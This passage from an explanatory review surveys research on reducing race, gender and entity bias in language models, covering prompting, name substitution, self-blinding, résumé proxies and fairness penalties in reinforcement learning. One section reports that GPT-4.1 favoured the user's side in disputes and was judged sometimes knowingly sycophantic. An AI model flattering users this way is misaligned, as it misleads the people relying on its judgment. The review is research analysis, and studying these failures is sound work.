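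| Training on paired prompts | Part of the learned response to the signal that differs within a pair | Responses to other signals of the same group |

### Instructions as a form of selection

According to *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024), stereotypes about jobs enter the training text through selection, because people write more often about male chief executives and female secretaries than about the reverse. The paper treats an instruction as a second selection. A model that follows the right instruction would answer as though the first selection had never linked gender and occupation. This is best read as an analogy, because a network computes its activations from the whole prompt, including the instruction.

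They distinguish three strategies:

- direct the model to facts that do not involve the group;
- state that the groups are equally represented, for example that drivers and teachers are as likely to be men as women;
- tell the model not to use information about the group.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the decision is independent of the group if all three strategies fully succeed. In their graph, the decision depends on the model's representation of neutral facts, F, and its representation of text about the group, T. The conclusion requires F and T to be *jointly* independent of the group, A, but the proof assumes only that each is independent of A on its own. For example, let A and F be independent fair coin flips, and let T be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither F nor T alone gives any information about A, but the two together reveal it exactly. Whether an instruction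 achieves any of this independence has to be tested by experiment.

Their main test used WinoBias, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, a driver offers a teacher a ride "but she had an accident on the way". The model first answers a neutral question: is it more likely that the driver had the accident or that the teacher did? The next prompt repeats the model's answer, says that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female, and asks whom "she" refers to. These are the accuracies, in percent, on sentences that need knowledge of the world:

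| Model | Usual prompt, against stereotype | Usual prompt, with stereotype | New prompt, against stereotype | New prompt, with stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.96 | 94.03 | 72.73 | 84.67 |
| Claude 2 | 67.57 | 92.13 | 74.08 | 75.17 |
| GPT-4 | 82.50 | 97.96 | 94.57 | 96.74 |

The gap almost closed for Claude 2, but mostly because accuracy fell by 17 points on sentences that fit the stereotype. A model that used a gender shortcut to get those sentences right should lose accuracy when it stops using the shortcut.

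Most of the improvement came from showing GPT-4 its own answer to the neutral question, which contains no pronoun, and little came from an instruction about gender. With the usual prompt, GPT-4 answered the neutral question correctly but the original one wrongly for 26.87% of the sentences that contradict a stereotype. Stating that the occupations were equally likely to be male or female reduced this only to 25.78%. Supplying GPT-4's answer to the neutral question reduced it to 5.29%, and doing both reduced it to 1.76%.

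The approach also raised GPT-4's accuracy on BBQ questions where the text gives the answer, from 68.36% to 97.58% for socioeconomic status and from 90.23% to 99.07% for race. These figures don't separate stereotyping from excessive caution, because answering "unknown" also counts as an error. In a third test, on yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, no combination of instructions eliminated the gap between groups.

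### Replacing a name with similar ones

Deleting a name can remove information the model needs. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) studied models that rely on what they learned in training about a person or company instead of on the text. When GPT-3.5 was given a sentence in which Bill Gates went to a Microsoft building and was asked for his relation to Microsoft in that sentence, it chose "founder" over "visitor".

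In one of the paper's graphs, the entity influences both the text and the answer, so it is a confounder. Reversing the arrow between entity and text gives a graph that fits the same data, and the paper treats the two as equivalent. However, they predict different results for interventions. With the arrow reversed, the entity is a mediator, and averaging over entities would remove part of the text's effect. The remedy is applied to the prompt and can be tested without knowing which way the arrow points.

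For a model like GPT-3.5, the remedy is to replace each name with a placeholder. The model suggests two similar entities, and the new prompt defines the placeholder as either the original name or one of those two, for example Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs. The names are in random order so the model can't match Gates with Microsoft by position. This method reached an F1 score of 71.8 on a test where the text contradicts what the model has memorized. With bare placeholders and no list of names, GPT-3.5 never answered from memory, but its score dropped to 37.9, apparently because the prompt no longer showed what kind of thing each placeholder stood for.

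Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained RoBERTa. Here the method replaces the numbers that represent a name with values from the region between the name and its three nearest neighbours. The second column of scores comes from a test set in which remembered facts about entities help less:

| Treatment of names | Usual test (F1) | Test with less entity bias (F1) |
|---|---|---|
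| Unchanged | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Masked | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Replaced at random by the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Blended with similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 |

This remedy works better for errors about particular people and companies than for disparities between groups. The names most similar to "Lakisha" would probably be other names common among Black Americans, so a list of them would still signal race. A list that mixed names from every group would hide race, but for most decisions, using it would differ little from deleting the name.

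### Ignoring an attribute and removing it

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, directly compared telling a model to ignore race and gender with removing them. They adapted an existing dataset into 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a promotion. Each came in eight versions, covering four racial groups and two genders, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither. For Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, they measured the log-odds of "yes" and calculated how far each answer was from the blinded one:

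| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Given a redacted copy after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of the blinded model. The first three instructions still reduced the differences between groups overall, although both models continued to favour Black people. With the redacted copy, no significant difference between groups remained. These results are compatible because an instruction that raises the log-odds of "yes" by 3 for everyone moves each answer away from the blinded one without creating a disparity. Some of the added distance may come from the extra wording, and adding the same instruction to the blinded prompt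 would measure that effect.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, neither used it in more than 1% of cases. GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned the person's race or gender in these calls, but when it was told to ignore them, a third of its calls contained a gendered pronoun.

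In a separate test, the researchers showed each model the answer that a copy of it gave when the attribute was correctly removed from the prompt. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the copy's than when they had no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. If removing the attribute is always right, software could redact the prompt and use the copy's answer directly. Letting the original model decide makes sense only if the attribute is sometimes relevant, but doing so could let the disparity return.

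GPT-4.1 can also return to favouring the user after seeing a blind verdict. In a test of 60 disputes, each prompt contained both parties' accounts, and only their order and the label "my side" changed. The model favoured the user by 9.34 units of log-odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.94 units. When shown the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user, it agreed 83% of the time if the verdict favoured the user and 76% if it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the label "my side" was still in its prompt and still influenced the answer.

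### Proxies that survive redaction

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with scores of at least 0.911. When the researchers removed one type of clue at a time from the résumés given to Gemini 3 Flash, leaving languages until last, its score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130 only when they removed the languages.

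An employer could delete a list of languages as easily as a name. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) therefore gave all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language entry and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but were right in only 8.6% to 69.0% of cases when the clues were faint. Deleting these descriptions would also remove evidence of experience that some employers want.

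The two studies differ on whether the clues affect decisions. Tan and colleagues found that 18 models favoured résumés with clues typical of Chinese and Caucasian men, and that asking the models for reasons sometimes made the disparities larger. Chen and Xiao found that any common effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies turn scores into outcomes. One of Tan and colleagues' measures is how often a group's résumé ties for the highest score for a job, so a résumé that scores one point lower can count as missing the shortlist. The results of pairwise comparisons also depend on the rules. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose, one comparison with Anglo résumés gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first.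 Once the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and averaged over both orders, so this problem cannot fully explain their results.

### Why a training penalty depends on the causal structure

Training can reduce a model's response to an attribute without removing it from the prompt. One way is to add a penalty when predictions differ between groups in the training records. Veitch and colleagues derived what a predictor's outputs should look like if it ignores an attribute Z. Let f(X) be the prediction from text X, and let Y be the outcome the model learns to predict:

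- If the text causes the outcome and a hidden confounder links Z and Y, f(X) should be independent of Z. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups.
- If the outcome causes the text, f(X) should be independent of Z among cases with the same Y.
- If the text causes the outcome and selection links Z and Y, the second condition applies again, provided that Z has no real bearing on Y.

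This creates a problem for the hiring example, where a background advantage and a newspaper's choice of stories led to the same proportions in the records. Suppose that half the applicants in each group in the newspaper market are strong, and that employers hire 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, whatever their names. Because the newspaper prefers stories about successful w applicants and unsuccessful b applicants, 57.2% of the w applicants in its archive are strong, compared with 42.8% of the b applicants.

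A predictor that uses only an applicant's strength ignores names, but its average prediction in the archive is still 0.543 for w applicants and 0.457 for b applicants, so a penalty for unequal averages would count against it. Its averages are equal among applicants with the same outcome, so the second condition is the right one here. In the market with the hidden advantage, a predictor that ignores names can have equal averages overall but unequal averages among applicants with the same outcome. A developer who has only names and outcomes cannot tell which penalty to use.

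The wrong penalty can make a model more sensitive to the attribute it is meant to ignore. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to recognise from a review whether a product was clothing, with positive or negative sentiment as the attribute to ignore. The kind of product influences the text, so the penalty should apply to differences within each outcome. Penalising overall differences instead made the model *more* sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. In another experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to common words such as "the". Changing the marker altered 1.4% of predicted labels with the right penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the wrong one.

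Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two groups can have the same distribution of predictions even if changing an individual's attribute would change that individual's prediction.

### Training on paired prompts

A developer who can edit the attribute directly does not need to know whether confounding or selection put it in the training text. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). A language model labelled 1,737 of the pairs as invariant, meaning both prompts should receive the same advice in the same tone.

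The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. They then trained it with a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The reinforcement learning improved the answers but widened the differences between groups.

The reward model was part of the cause. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher under prompts about White people and men. A constant advantage has no effect on training, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also favored answers written for the group in the prompt. Scoring an answer under the White prompt instead of the Black one added 0.331 points if it was written for a White user, but only 0.153 if it was written for a Black user. Training therefore rewarded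 the language model for tailoring its answers to each group, even where the group was irrelevant.

The obvious correction is to penalise any difference between the average scores for the two groups. However, the scores under two prompts have no common scale. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, by minimising

−log σ(score(x, y⁺) − score(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Adding 10 to every score under prompt x leaves the difference, and so the training objective, unchanged.

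Demir and colleagues solve this by scoring both sets of answers under one prompt. Suppose that answers to a woman average 5 and answers to a man average 6, each under its own prompt. The method changes the gendered words in the man's answers and scores them again under the woman's prompt. If they now average 5, the apparent gap was only a difference in scale. If they average 5.4, the man's answers are better by 0.4 according to the reward model. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the answers to them, and τ the rule that swaps the words. The method calculates

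D = E[score(x, y)] − E[score(x, τ(y′))]
D′ = E[score(x′, y′)] − E[score(x′, τ(y))]

and adds a penalty based on ½D² + ½D′² to the ordinary objective. Any constant attached to a prompt cancels within D or D′.

Training can reduce the penalty as easily by lowering an average that is too high as by raising one that is too low, so only the ordinary reward prevents it from equalising the groups by making answers worse. The model can also give women and men different advice and still have equal averages, as long as the reward model rates the advice equally.

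### What the paired training achieved

After 1,000 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the lowest-rated open-ended answers. The model trained with one-prompt scoring received the highest ratings, and it scored similarly to the ordinarily trained model on prompts about no particular group. Three language models rated the answers. They often gave identical scores, but their agreement beyond chance was only fair.

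A stricter method, which penalised differences in the probability of each next token, did worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a male or female "change management executive", the model trained this way began both answers similarly but then gave the woman additional duties as a champion of gender inclusion. The average divergence between its token probabilities for the two prompts was only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, so small differences at each token can add up to different answers. BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, showed no difference between the methods, which suggests that such tests miss some of these failures.

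None of the methods removed the disparity that reinforcement learning created, though they slowed its growth. Every model ended with a larger gap on DiscrimEval than the model before reinforcement learning, which was nearly invariant but less helpful.

The rule τ also swaps only explicit words such as "she" and "Black", not names or indirect clues. Training on pairs that differ in stated race might carry over to names or dialect, but Tonneau and colleagues found that changing the cue can reverse a disparity, so there is little reason to assume it will. A developer would need to test each cue separately, or include several kinds in the training pairs.

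### When the group should affect the answer

Some answers should change with the group. Li and colleagues give the example of gender in medical treatment, and a system that deletes "female" from a request for notable female filmmakers cannot answer it correctly. Demir and colleagues labelled 379 pairs as dependent, because a correct answer requires the group information. They labelled 466 as agnostic, because an answer may either use or ignore that information, as with advice before a blind date.

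A second experiment used invariant, dependent and group-free prompts together in training and applied the penalty only to the invariant pairs. Ratings for the dependent answers stayed close to those of the starting model, while ordinary training lowered them. But when the right answer required treating groups differently, the model trained with one-prompt scoring answered fewer benchmark questions correctly than the ordinarily trained model. Its gap on DiscrimEval also grew as large as under ordinary training, so the benefit on that test disappeared.

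The labels determine what the penalty removes. Demir and colleagues label positively framed requests as invariant by default, and label a pair as dependent only if the reviewer can name the specific content that should differ. They acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree with these choices. They plan to release the pairs without the rubrics used to judge the answers.
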